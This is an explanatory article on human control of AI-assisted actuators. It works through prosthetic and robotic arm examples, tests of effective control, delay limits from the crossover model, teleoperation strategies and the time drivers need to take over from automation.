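# Human control of AI-driven actuators in closed loops

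## What does it mean for a person to control a closed loop?

In a closed loop, a system senses the result of an action and uses it to choose the next action. A thermostat and a heater form one, and so do a driver, a steering wheel and a road. The actuator is the part that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, a steering rack, a prosthetic hand, or an electrode that makes a muscle contract. In many prostheses, exoskeletons, cars, aircraft and remote robots, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system now drive the same actuator, and the results feed back to both. Whether the person still controls the actuator depends on what control means, so the word needs a definition that an engineer could check on a working device.

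### The parts of the loop

A woman with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) might use a powered arm on her wheelchair to drink from a cup on the table. The goal is to bring the cup to her lips upright. The sensors are her eyes, a camera on the arm and force gauges in its fingers. A controller compares the sensor input with the goal and issues the next command. This loop has two controllers, her brain and the arm's software. An algorithm called a decoder turns her brain or muscle signals into commands for the arm. The actuators are the motors in the joints and fingers, and the controlled object is the hand with whatever it holds. If the hand drifts to the left of the cup, she sees the error and the camera detects it. She, the software or both correct it, the motors move, and the cycle repeats.

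In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) describe person and machine as two loops, each with an input, a reference (the desired state) and an output. In their example, a technician controls an industrial oven by reading the thermometer, keeping a target temperature in mind and turning the dials, while an automatic controller does the same job with a sensor, a setpoint and a heater. They offer the model as a conceptual framework that nobody has yet validated, but it helps locate where control fails. The woman can lose control of the arm at the input because she cannot feel the cup, at the reference because the software has a different cup as its target, or at the output because her command never reaches the motors. Researchers have worked on all three problems. On the input side, the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes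 a paralysed man whose implant drives a robotic arm from his motor cortex and returns a sense of touch by stimulating his sensory cortex.

### Direct, shared and supervisory control

Under direct control, only the person's commands move the actuator. Andreasen Struijk, Egsgaard and colleagues (2017), in *Wireless intraoral tongue control of an assistive robotic arm*, showed that a person with tetraplegia can operate all 14 movements of a robotic arm with the tongue, using a sensor system inside the mouth. The drawback of direct control is that the user has to specify everything.

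In shared control, person and machine both contribute to the command at the same time. In the experiment in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016), two people with tetraplegia steered a robotic arm with brain signals. The software tracked the objects on the table, inferred from the arm's movement when the user meant to pick one up, and mixed its own grasping commands into the user's. Both participants moved objects more successfully this way than with brain signals alone.

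In supervisory control, the machine carries out the action while a person sets goals, watches and may intervene. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967 for a remote robot (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, 2018). A summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The woman would be a supervisor if she selected "drink" and an autonomous robot, such as the one in *Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking* (2021), did the rest.

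Real devices mix these arrangements. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* (2024) reports on a patient who used two robotic arms to eat with a fork and knife. Programmed routines controlled some of the movements and brain signals controlled others, and the patient completed 85% of the two-handed tasks.

In policy debates, a person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot complete its action without the person's input, and "on the loop" when the machine goes ahead unless the person intervenes. Direct and shared control put the user in the loop, and supervisory control usually puts the user on it. Neither phrase specifies who makes the decision. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) describe operators who must decide using only information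 from the machine, which they cannot independently evaluate. Such an operator is in the loop but may contribute almost nothing. Douer and Meyer used information theory to compute how much a person contributes to the final output, and found that the human share was often low even in designs that gave the person major functions. Their model assumes a stable system with known characteristics and ignores timing, so its numbers do not apply directly to a moving arm, but a person in the loop with a moving arm may also contribute very little.

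### Four tests of effective control

The effective controller is the party whose goals decide what the actuator does, in time to matter, also when the other party's commands differ. An observer can check this with four tests:

1. The output changes when the person's command changes.
2. It changes soon enough.
3. The person's goal prevails when the two conflict.
4. The person can stop the action.

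If there is only one cup on the table and the camera has found it, the arm may well reach it whatever the woman does. An engineer could test this by feeding the decoder a recording of her brain signals from another day. If the arm still brings the cup, her commands were not changing the output. A high success rate does not show whether the user's commands matter. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, which the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) summarises, a paralysed participant could not finish a pick-and-place task with a robotic arm without an AI "copilot" and succeeded 93% of the time with it. The copilot was clearly necessary, but measuring how much the participant's signals contributed requires the opposite comparison, with the copilot running and the signals scrambled. Putting more objects on the table also helps, because the user then has to choose between them.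 One participant in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics* attempted such a task.

How soon is soon enough depends on what is happening to the cup. In a coffee-making task in *Regenerative peripheral nerve interfaces (RPNIs) and implanted electrodes improve online control* (2026), the designers of a powered hand set a decision threshold of 150 milliseconds for a change of grip and added a ramp that held back the hand's speed over 500 milliseconds. They did so on purpose, to prevent sudden movements. For choosing between two cups this delay hardly matters. But a cup in free fall drops about 11 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, so a user who had to catch a slip through that channel would fail the test every time. (Delay can also make a loop oscillate, which is a separate problem.)

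The conflict test is the hardest to pass and the easiest to overlook. Suppose the camera locks on to the coffee nearest the hand, but the woman wants the water behind it. Her command may clearly influence the output, shifting the hand's path by several centimetres, yet the fingers still close on the coffee. Abbink and colleagues' design rule is that in a conflict the robot should give the human both the time and the ability to influence it. Their example is a brain-controlled wheelchair, which has to signal a turn early enough for the user to overrule it.

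When a protective limit in the software blocks a command that would swing the cup into her face, it probably still serves her goal, because either the decoder misread her or she misjudged the distance. The test therefore refers to goals rather than single commands. But this lets a designer defend almost any override as what the user really wanted. An experimenter can close this loophole by telling the user which cup to fetch, withholding that information from the software, and counting how often the right cup arrives.

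A user needs a way to stop the actuator that is separate from the way they start it. *Assisting drinking with an affordable BCI-controlled wearable robot and electrical stimulation* (2014) divided drinking from a glass into eleven phases. The user started each phase by imagining a movement and ended it with a soft clench of the jaw, so stopping did not depend on decoding brain signals. The five volunteers were healthy people simulating stroke patients, so the trial provides little evidence of how reliably a patient could clench on time. If the arm freezes with hot coffee tilted over the user's lap, the stop signal has worked but the user is still in danger, so the test should count only stops that end in a safe position.

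*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a related list of what a person needs to oversee an AI system: causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The paper uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to have an effect, such as a stop button that does not work. Causal power covers most of what the four tests measure. Knowledge and self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention, help to explain why a person fails them. A user who cannot see the second cup, or whose mind has wandered, sends the command late or not at all. Fitting intentions matter less for the arm, because an appointed overseer may want the wrong thing, but the arm is judged by the woman's own wish to drink.

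### Fast loops inside slow ones

Nobody could pass these tests for every motor at every moment, and nobody needs to, because control loops are nested. Abbink and colleagues divide a task into strategic, tactical, operational and execution levels, and each level sets the goal for the one below it. For the arm, these might be the decision to drink, the choice of a cup and how to approach it, the path and speed of the hand, and the force of each motor.

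The levels run at very different speeds. *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) orders feedback loops on the cognitive scientist Allen Newell's time scale for human action, where a neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds, a deliberate act about 100 milliseconds, a simple operation about a second, and a whole task minutes or hours. Loops in which a device adapts to its user can take months or years. The drinking experiment with the jaw clench indicates roughly where the user fits on this scale. Its volunteers took an average of 127 seconds to complete eleven phases, or roughly 11.5 seconds a phase, whereas finger forces have to change far faster.

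*Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person using brain signals to control a robot with a flexible body should choose targets and modes, and leave contact and grip to fast local controllers. Brain signals carry few distinct commands and are slow and noisy, while a soft gripper needs continuous adjustment of pressure and stiffness. According to the paper, trying to run the innermost control layer would overload the user and make the robot unstable. This is a position paper that proposes principles for others to test.

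The question "who controls the arm?" therefore has no single answer. The machine can be the effective controller of grip force while the woman is the effective controller of which cup she gets, and her independence depends mostly on the choice of cup. But the inner loop can restrict that choice. If the grip routine works only on cups with handles and the water is in a glass, she will get coffee even if she wanted water.

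### Why a controller needs enough responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the mathematical reason for this division of labour in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game on a table of outcomes. A disturbance, D, picks a row. A regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R wants the same good outcome every time. Ashby then assumed that no outcome appears twice in a column, which means that R can never meet two different disturbances with the same response and get the same result. With r rows and c columns, R cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than r/c. Measured in logarithms, where V stands for variety (the number of distinguishable states) and O for the outcome, this becomes

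V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Under the law of requisite variety, the more distinct responses a controller has, the fewer outcomes it may have to allow. Suppose that 64 different things can go wrong with a cup in the hand, such as a slip, a knock or an unexpected weight, and that each needs its own correction. A user who can send four distinct commands can cut the 64 outcomes to 16 at best (in bits, 6 − 2 = 4). A finger controller with 64 responses could in principle cut them to one, an upright cup. The law sets only a lower bound on the number of outcomes, so a machine with enough responses can still choose the wrong ones.

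Passive design reduces how much control is needed. If soft finger pads make the disturbances equivalent in groups of four, the minimum number of possible outcomes with the same four commands falls from 16 to 4. Speed also matters, because a regulator cannot correct more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. That is about 6.3 bits per second, so the bridge cannot fully correct for gusts, shoals and traffic that demand more.

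The party with the most responses need not set the goal. Ashby adds a controller, C, who chooses the target and gives R its orders, and shows that if R regulates perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome. The woman then needs only as many commands as she has goals, and letting the machine handle the grip gives her more control over her drink.

All of this depends on the regulator, R, following her commands. A regulator blocks variation that it treats as disturbance. If the software classifies her late swerve towards the water as tremor or decoder noise, it will cancel the swerve as efficiently as it cancels a slip, and a better regulator will cancel it more effectively. Good performance by the machine therefore cannot replace the conflict test.

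### Control, the feeling of control, and responsibility

Control in this sense depends on what would have happened if the person had given a different command. It is separate from the sense of agency, the feeling of causing a movement, and a user could have either without the other. Participants' feelings did match their real options in *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than those who had one. But an engineer still has to change the command and watch the arm to find out whether it responds to its user's commands.

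A person can also be legally responsible for an outcome they had little control over. Douer and Meyer distinguish the duties that come with an operator's role (role responsibility) from the operator's actual contribution to the outcome (causal responsibility), and both from legal and moral responsibility. The law may hold an operator fully liable even if they lack the authority to act, have the authority but face a system too opaque to steer, or act freely but barely change the odds of a bad result. Douer and Meyer call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the arm scalds a carer and the woman is listed as its operator, she may have to answer for the injury even if clenching her jaw would not have stopped the arm.

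## How much delay can a human controller tolerate?

The second test of effective control is whether the actuator responds soon enough. Suppose the woman with the powered arm sees the hand drifting to the left of her cup and steers it to the right. If the arm responds half a second late, she still sees the old error after she has sent enough correction, so she keeps steering and the hand passes the cup on the other side. Her correction back is also late, so the hand swings from side to side. The swings die out if she corrects gently and grow if she corrects firmly. She can therefore tolerate less delay when she needs to remove errors quickly. The relevant delay is the loop delay, the total time from an event to the effect of the corrected action, which includes her reaction time and the delays in the decoder, any transmission and the motors.

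### Gain, crossover frequency and phase margin

Gain is how strongly a person corrects an error of a given size. If the hand is 10 centimetres from the cup and she commands a speed of 30 centimetres per second, her gain is 3 per second. A higher gain removes errors faster. Without delay, a gain of 3 per second would shrink the error to 37% of its previous size every third of a second.

The crossover frequency marks how fast an error can change before the loop stops keeping up with it. If someone sways a tray with the cup on it slowly from side to side, the hand can follow, but if the tray sways fast, the cup has turned back before the hand gets going. At the crossover frequency, the loop's response to a swaying error is as large as the error. Below it, feedback removes much of the error, and well above it, feedback removes almost none. For an arm whose speed follows the command, the crossover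 frequency has the same value as the gain, so here it is 3 radians per second (rad/s), or about one full sway every 2.1 seconds.

A full sway is 360 degrees, so a correction that lags by 180 degrees arrives when the error has changed sides and pushes it further out. The phase margin is how many more degrees of lag the loop could have at the crossover frequency before the total reached 180. At a margin of zero, the sways never die out. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a designer wants a high gain so that errors disappear quickly, but the loop's response must drop below the size of the error before the lag reaches 180 degrees.

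### The crossover model

The American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues worked out how a person behaves as part of such a loop. In one set of recordings, a professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and tried to keep a randomly wandering error at zero on a screen. The pilot's delay depended on how the controlled object responded to the stick. When the stick set the object's speed, the pilot's output was a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the object's acceleration, copying the error would have made the loop unstable, so the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to about 0.43 seconds. When the object tended to run away by itself, the delay fell to 0.07 seconds.

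The pilot changed with the machine in such a way that the two together behaved almost the same each time. Near the crossover frequency, person plus machine act like

ω e^(−τs) / s

where ω is the crossover frequency and τ is the loop delay. The 1/s means that the output accumulates the commands over time, as the position of the hand accumulates its speed. The factor e^(−τs) is a pure delay of τ seconds.

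The phase margin follows in three steps. Accumulation makes a regular sway lag by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, at any frequency. The delay adds a lag of ωτ radians at the crossover frequency, and one radian is about 57.3 degrees. Subtracting both lags from 180 leaves

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ωτ

With ω = 3 rad/s and τ = 0.3 seconds, ωτ is 0.9 and the phase margin is about 38 degrees. The woman's hand overshoots the cup a little and settles. If a slower decoder adds 0.2 seconds of delay, ωτ rises to 1.5 and the margin falls to about 4 degrees, so the hand swings past the cup repeatedly before it settles. To restore the 38-degree margin, she has to lower ω to 1.8 rad/s, which means commanding 18 centimetres per second instead of 30 for a 10-centimetre error. At the original 3 rad/s, the loop becomes unstable when the total delay reaches 0.52 seconds.

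The same calculation gives the maximum speed for other delays. The last row combines a 3.5-second transmission delay, used in one of the experiments below, with 0.3 seconds for all other sources of delay.

| Loop delay | Crossover frequency for a 38° margin | One full sway at that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 3.0 rad/s | 2.1 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.8 rad/s | 3.5 s |
| 1.0 s | 0.9 rad/s | 7.0 s |
| 3.8 s | 0.24 rad/s | 27 s |

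At this margin, one full sway at crossover takes about seven times the loop delay. A user who wants no overshoot has to be slower. In the model, the limit for this is ωτ = 0.37, or 1.2 rad/s for a delay of 0.3 seconds.

The pilot's recordings also show that, with a poorly chosen type of command, the person's own delay can use up most of the delay the loop can tolerate. At a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s, a person who needs 0.14 seconds to respond leaves 0.38 seconds for sensors, software, transmission and motors, while one who needs 0.43 seconds leaves only 0.09. These figures are rough because the experimenters estimated the pilot's delays by sliding paper traces over one another, and the pilot's crossover frequency varied between tasks. They still suggest that letting a user command an arm's speed rather than its acceleration may help as much as a faster computer.

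The model describes a practised person who gives full attention to one direction of movement and sees only the current error. A driver with a clear view of the road can start to turn before any error appears, and someone reaching for a cup can plan most of the movement in advance. Delay affects planned movements less, but it limits what the person can do when something unexpected happens.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

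In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's attempts to stop an aircraft from swinging keep it swinging. In the crossover model this happens when ωτ reaches π/2, about 1.57, and each full swing lasts four times the loop delay. With a half-second delay, the aircraft's nose would rise and fall once every two seconds. A milder form appeared in the recordings of the instructor pilot. When the stick controlled acceleration, the output contained an almost regular swing that was absent from the signal the pilot was following.

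The space shuttle prototype Enterprise began to oscillate in this way just before touchdown on a test flight in October 1977, and settled after its commander eased off the controls. Easing off works because it lowers the gain. It is hard to do near the ground, where a pilot wants to correct every small error at once and so tends to raise the gain when the loop has the least margin for it.

During such an oscillation, the pilot has full authority over the aircraft. Each command changes the output, and no one else is giving conflicting commands, yet the aircraft does not do what the pilot wants. More authority would make the oscillation worse. Software can cause the same problem by adding delay. It can also do so by correcting the same error as the person, because the two corrections add up to a higher gain. If the woman in the example responds to a 10-centimetre error with 18 centimetres per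 second and the arm's software adds another 12, the loop is back at 3 rad/s, even though she has slowed down as she should.

### Moving and waiting

Continuous control breaks down at short transmission delays. In early experiments with remote manipulators, operators could not coordinate hand and eye at a delay of 0.3 seconds. That fits the worked example, where adding 0.3 seconds would take the loop past its limit of 0.52 seconds. People can still handle objects through delays of several seconds because they stop trying to control continuously.

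*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) measured how long volunteers took to complete a simple task, grasping a small block with a device that moved in two directions, at different delays of up to 3.2 seconds. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), most operators spontaneously adopted what Ferrell called a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, held still until they could see its result, then made the next one. Their behaviour was so regular that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with delay from data he had collected without it.

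Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a manipulator that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand in six directions. He delayed the camera picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video recorder and playing the same tape on a second one further along. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate over a peg, each in an easier and a harder version. They sat behind black drapes and wore headphones playing white noise, so they had only the delayed picture to go on. All three moved and then waited, although nobody had told them to. They moved too far at first, but overshot less with practice.

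Each wait lengthened the task by slightly more than the delay itself. A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs five waits would take around 28 seconds at Black's delay. Precise movements needed many more waits than coarse ones, so the delay consistently increased the share of time operators spent on final positioning. The study had only three participants, too few to show how much people differ, but its results are consistent with Ferrell's and come from a more realistic machine.

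Move-and-wait works at any delay, because the operator never responds to an outdated picture. Astronauts have used much the same technique to berth large payloads with the robotic arms of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where there was no transmission delay but the load had to settle between commands. However, the operator can't control any movement that happens between one look and the next. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, a wooden block will stay where it is, but a tilted cup of coffee may spill before the operator can react. Black's operators also found it hard to hold still, since breathing alone moved the control enough to spoil a precise alignment. Black had switched off the force feedback, and they sometimes pressed the jaws into the table so hard that the manipulator stuck, which could take them several cycles to correct.

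### Remote surgery, remote driving and delays that vary

Surgeons and drivers cannot always pause to wait out a delay. A surgeon can pause between stitches, for example, but not while a vessel is bleeding. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, tested how people guided an industrial robot arm along a prescribed path at delays from 0 to 2.5 seconds. In early trials the participants began to move and pause, as Ferrell's had done, so the study imposed a pace and a time limit to stop them. It measured path length and path error as well as the time taken. Participants who may pause can protect their accuracy by taking longer, so a test that reports only accuracy may make a long delay look harmless.

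A remote driver can pause even less, because the car keeps moving, covering 7 metres in half a second at 50 kilometres per hour. Steering at low and moderate speeds resembles the task in which the pilot's stick set a speed, where the pilot needed only 0.14 seconds. If the driver sees only the lane markings close to the car, steering becomes more like the acceleration task, where the pilot needed 0.43 seconds. A wide camera view of the road ahead may therefore help a remote driver as much as a faster network.

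Over a network, the delay also changes from moment to moment. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) list its sources in remote driving. Video, sensor data and commands take time to travel, and that time depends on the vehicle's location, network congestion and the weather. Reaction times differ between operators and situations, and the vehicle may also respond late.

A varying delay is harder to tolerate than a constant one with the same average. If the loop delay varies between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, the average of 0.4 seconds leaves a margin of about 21 degrees at 3 rad/s, but only 4 degrees remain when the delay reaches 0.5 seconds. To be safe, the driver has to steer at 1.8 rad/s throughout, as if the delay were always 0.5 seconds. The formula assumes a fixed delay, so it is only approximate when the delay changes during a manoeuvre. A varying delay also affects operators who wait for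 each command to take effect. If the delay ranges from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, the operator has to wait 3.5 seconds to be sure that a command has had its effect. If nothing has happened after two seconds, the operator cannot tell whether the command is late or lost, and may send it twice.

Engineers can remove the variation in delay by holding every signal until the longest expected delay has passed, but the driver's control loop is then always slow. Ji and colleagues instead stabilise the remote operator's control by adding an act-and-wait strategy, which alternates short periods of action with periods of waiting for the result. Ferrell's operators did something similar of their own accord. When software sets the timing, however, the driver no longer chooses when to correct, and a child may step into the road during a waiting period.

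### Muscle signals and assistance gain

An arm exoskeleton has to act in time with the muscles it assists. Electrodes on the skin detect a muscle's electrical activity about 10 to 100 milliseconds before the muscle produces force, according to the review *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Costanzi, Dimo and colleagues, 2026). The device can use this gap, called the electromechanical delay, to decode the signal and drive its motors. The gap is short compared with the 150 to 250 milliseconds of muscle activity that many machine-learning decoders analyse at a time, and it varies with the muscle, its fatigue and the position of the joint. When the person relaxes, muscle force can outlast the electrical signal by even longer than this delay, so a device that follows the signal closely may withdraw its help while the user is still lifting.

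Delay becomes more serious when the exoskeleton is strong. In the simplest scheme, the device estimates the user's force and adds β times as much. The device's share of the total force, which is one form of assistance weight and is written α, is then

α = β / (1 + β)

If the device adds as much force as the user produces, β is 1 and α is 0.5. The total force is (1 + β) times the user's own, so the loop gain rises by the same factor unless the user applies less force.

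The crossover model gives a rough estimate of this possible effect. For a user whose unassisted loop has a crossover frequency of 1.5 rad/s, assistance would make the loop unstable once α reached about 0.71 with a loop delay of 0.3 seconds, or about 0.52 with a delay of 0.5 seconds. These limits apply only to a user who does not adapt, and they assume that the muscle's force and the motor's force are equally late.

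Experiments have found instability in this region. Costanzi and colleagues report that an elbow exoskeleton could become unstable when its torque approached or exceeded the user's own, at an α of around 0.5. But they also estimate an α of about 0.55 for another device, whose wearers moved as smoothly as they did without help, though its hardware did not allow tests at higher levels. They consider delay a possible explanation for the instability but note that nobody has shown it accounts for the measured limits.

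Other devices have carried nearly the whole load, with α close to 1, and stayed stable in slow or almost static tasks. These devices use the muscle signal to estimate the weight of the lifted object and then support it. They are probably stable because they do not amplify every quick change in the signal, so a small correction by the user stays small. But the user has less direct control. For example, if the device has estimated the weight of a full cup of coffee and the user then drinks it, the device pushes upwards too hard until it revises the estimate.

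### Predictive displays

When the delay comes from transmission, a predictive display can show the operator the expected effect of a command before the delayed video does. In the display described in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, a NASA summary, the operator's commands go both to the distant arm and to a computer model of it, which appears as a line figure over the delayed video. The figure responds at once, so the operator steers it to the target, and the real arm follows seconds later. Displays of this kind have cut the time needed for simple handling tasks by more than 70%.

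In the crossover model, the display takes the transmission delay out of the loop between the operator and the drawing. With 0.3 seconds of delay left in that loop, the operator can again work at 3 rad/s. But this holds only for the operator's own commands, because the computer has a record of what was sent to the arm but no early information about what happens at the other end. If the cup slips or someone moves it, the operator still sees this only in the delayed video, and the correction still takes the full delay to reach the arm.

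With prediction, the operator controls a simulation instead of responding directly to the real scene, so the actuator does what they intend only as far as the simulation is accurate. If the model gets the arm's length wrong by two centimetres, the real arm will be two centimetres off at the cup, and the operator will find out only when the delayed image arrives. Prediction therefore suits a fixed scene with a well-measured robot, but helps little with soft tissue or a crowded road.

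In some exoskeletons, the decoder makes up for the device's delays by predicting the user's muscle force a fraction of a second ahead, according to Costanzi and colleagues. This prediction drives the motor as well as informing the user, so if the user changes their mind in that fraction of a second, the arm is already moving.

### Fast local automation

The other remedy is to leave the fast inner loops to a controller next to the actuator. In *Space teleoperation through time delay*, Sheridan (1993) reviewed thirty years of work and described a range of such arrangements, called supervisory control. The robot may control just how firmly it presses and how much it gives way on contact, or it may carry out larger parts of the task by itself. The person then controls a slower loop, in which a delay of seconds may do no harm. However, they can no longer shape the fast part of the movement, and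 if they have to take back control of it in an emergency, they need extra time to notice and understand the problem.

When a cup slips in an uninjured hand, reflexes can begin to tighten the grip within 50 milliseconds. Most users of a prosthetic hand have to see the slip first. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) examines how early an automatic reflex should intervene. A basic body-powered prosthesis has no motor. The user closes the hand by pulling a cable with the opposite shoulder, and feels the grip through the same cable.

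Twenty people without limb differences wore a shoulder harness connected to a desktop device. On a screen, they held a one-kilogram virtual object that began to slip at an unpredictable moment. In seven conditions, the machine started to close the gripper between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip began, in steps of 100. In an eighth, the machine did not help. The machine took 200 milliseconds to close the gripper by 8 millimetres, which was enough to stop the object without the participant's help. Each person completed 20 trials in every condition.

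Without help from the reflex, the participants' median reaction time was 380 milliseconds. A reflex that started immediately shortened the fall by an average of 25 centimetres. One that started after 500 milliseconds shortened it by 2.5 centimetres, and one that started after 600 milliseconds had no measurable benefit. The timing also affected how much in control of the gripper participants felt. The object on the screen was endlessly long, so nobody could drop it. With a real cup, a difference of 25 centimetres would usually determine whether the cup stayed in the hand.

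These distances do not carry over directly to a worn prosthesis, because the participants were new to shoulder control, the device gave them no sense of the object's weight, and squeezing too hard had no consequences. The order of events is more informative. A reflex that starts at once finishes closing the gripper after 200 milliseconds, well before a typical participant begins to react, so the machine effectively controls the grip during the slip. Davis and colleagues limited the machine's power by adding its movement to the participant's instead of replacing it. Participants could partly or fully cancel the help by moving the shoulder the other way, using the same cable that closed the hand. Some seem to have weakened the help this way by accident, and even with assistance the object sometimes fell more than 20 centimetres.

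The arrangement suits the woman with the cup as long as she wants to hold it. If she hands the cup to a carer, it moves between the fingers much as it does in a slip, and a reflex that responds to movement alone will tighten the grip. In the experiment, the machine kept its extra grip until the trial ended and then reset. Davis and colleagues note that deciding how and when to let go in real use is not trivial. The reflex can act without her in a slip because there is no time to consult her, but a handover takes a second or more, which is long enough for her command to open the hand to arrive and take effect.

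## Can a person who supervises a machine take over in time?

A supervisor who lets a machine run the fast inner loops needs extra time to take back control of them in an emergency, and remains effectively in control only if that time is available.

### The time budget

A supervisor who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do about it, and act. The takeover works only if

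t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

where t_harm is the time left until nobody can prevent the harm. That moment comes before the harm itself. At 70 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 24 metres to stop even under very hard braking, so a driver who starts to brake one second before reaching an obstacle will hit it.

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports how long each step of a takeover took on a Swedish test track. Volunteers sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver in the back controlled it with a second wheel and pedals. They could read or use a phone until, after half an hour, a tone and a message told them to take over. For 17 of them, the car was then nine seconds away from a stationary dummy car, which the vehicle in front soon hid from view. Six seconds after the request, the vehicle in front swerved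 aside and the dummy car reappeared. The times below are averages for these 17 volunteers, and the distances assume a steady 70 kilometres per hour.

| Event | Time after the request | Distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Driver glances at the display | 0.8 s | 159 m |
| Driver puts a hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 122 m |
| Driver looks at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 109 m |
| Driver has switched off the automation | 4.4 s | 89 m |
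| Driver keeps their eyes on the road from now on | 5.7 s | 64 m |
| Vehicle in front swerves aside | 6.0 s | 58 m |
| Car would reach the obstacle | 9.0 s | 0 m |

Every driver steered around the obstacle, but the average driver had settled their eyes on the road only 0.3 seconds before it came into view. If the request had come only when the obstacle appeared, three seconds away, the average driver would have reached it 1.4 seconds before switching off the automation. Drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to do this, so a car that lets them take over by braking would save some of this time. The volunteers were Volvo employees who had practised the procedure and knew that a request might come, so other drivers may well be slower.

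### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

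In experiments that compared a long with a short time budget, drivers with the long one took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reflects motivation more than ability, since people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, probably because freeing the hands takes longer than processing the warning. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. A real emergency is often a driver's first, so experiments that average over repeated takeovers probably underestimate how long drivers would take. Age made no consistent difference.

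The 2.72-second average is a poor basis for a safe time budget, because crashes come from the slowest responses and the average excludes drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A fast takeover can also be a bad one, because drivers in a hurry tend to brake or swerve violently. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) call the time left in the budget after the driver has taken over the "takeover buffer". Recommended budgets in the experiments they reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. However, a driver who sees no danger may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

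Tests in real cars suggest that extra warning time helps drivers more than simulator studies implied. According to an earlier review cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers take 0.27 seconds longer to take over for each additional second of warning. At that rate, drivers given 18 seconds of warning should have taken about 2.4 seconds longer than those given nine. On the test track they took only about 0.6 seconds longer, a difference that could be due to chance, and they steered around the obstacle more gently. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), thirty people took over four times each on public roads, and all of them switched off the automation within ten seconds. This is reassuring if the car can give 15 seconds of warning, but with nine, the slowest drivers might have been too late.

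The danger of a collision can keep growing after the automation switches off. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed recordings from cars with driver assistance that steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. It took a median of about 2.1 seconds for the car to stop closing in or for the safety margin to recover. A takeover time that ends when the driver first touches the pedal therefore leaves out part of the time the driver needs.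 The recordings contain only cases in which the driver did take over, so they cannot show how often drivers fail to.

### Why watching is not enough

Drivers told to supervise a car may respond worse to an obstacle than drivers who are free to read, even though watching the road should make them quicker. In an earlier test-track experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, drivers supervised a nearly perfect assistance system for half an hour and then met the same kind of obstacle without any warning. About a third of them crashed, and those who did said they had expected the car to act. Drivers who had been free to read all avoided the obstacle, because a request had made it clear that the driving was now up to them. The two experiments used different cars and drivers, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that an instruction to keep watching is a weak safeguard.

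In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who see people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

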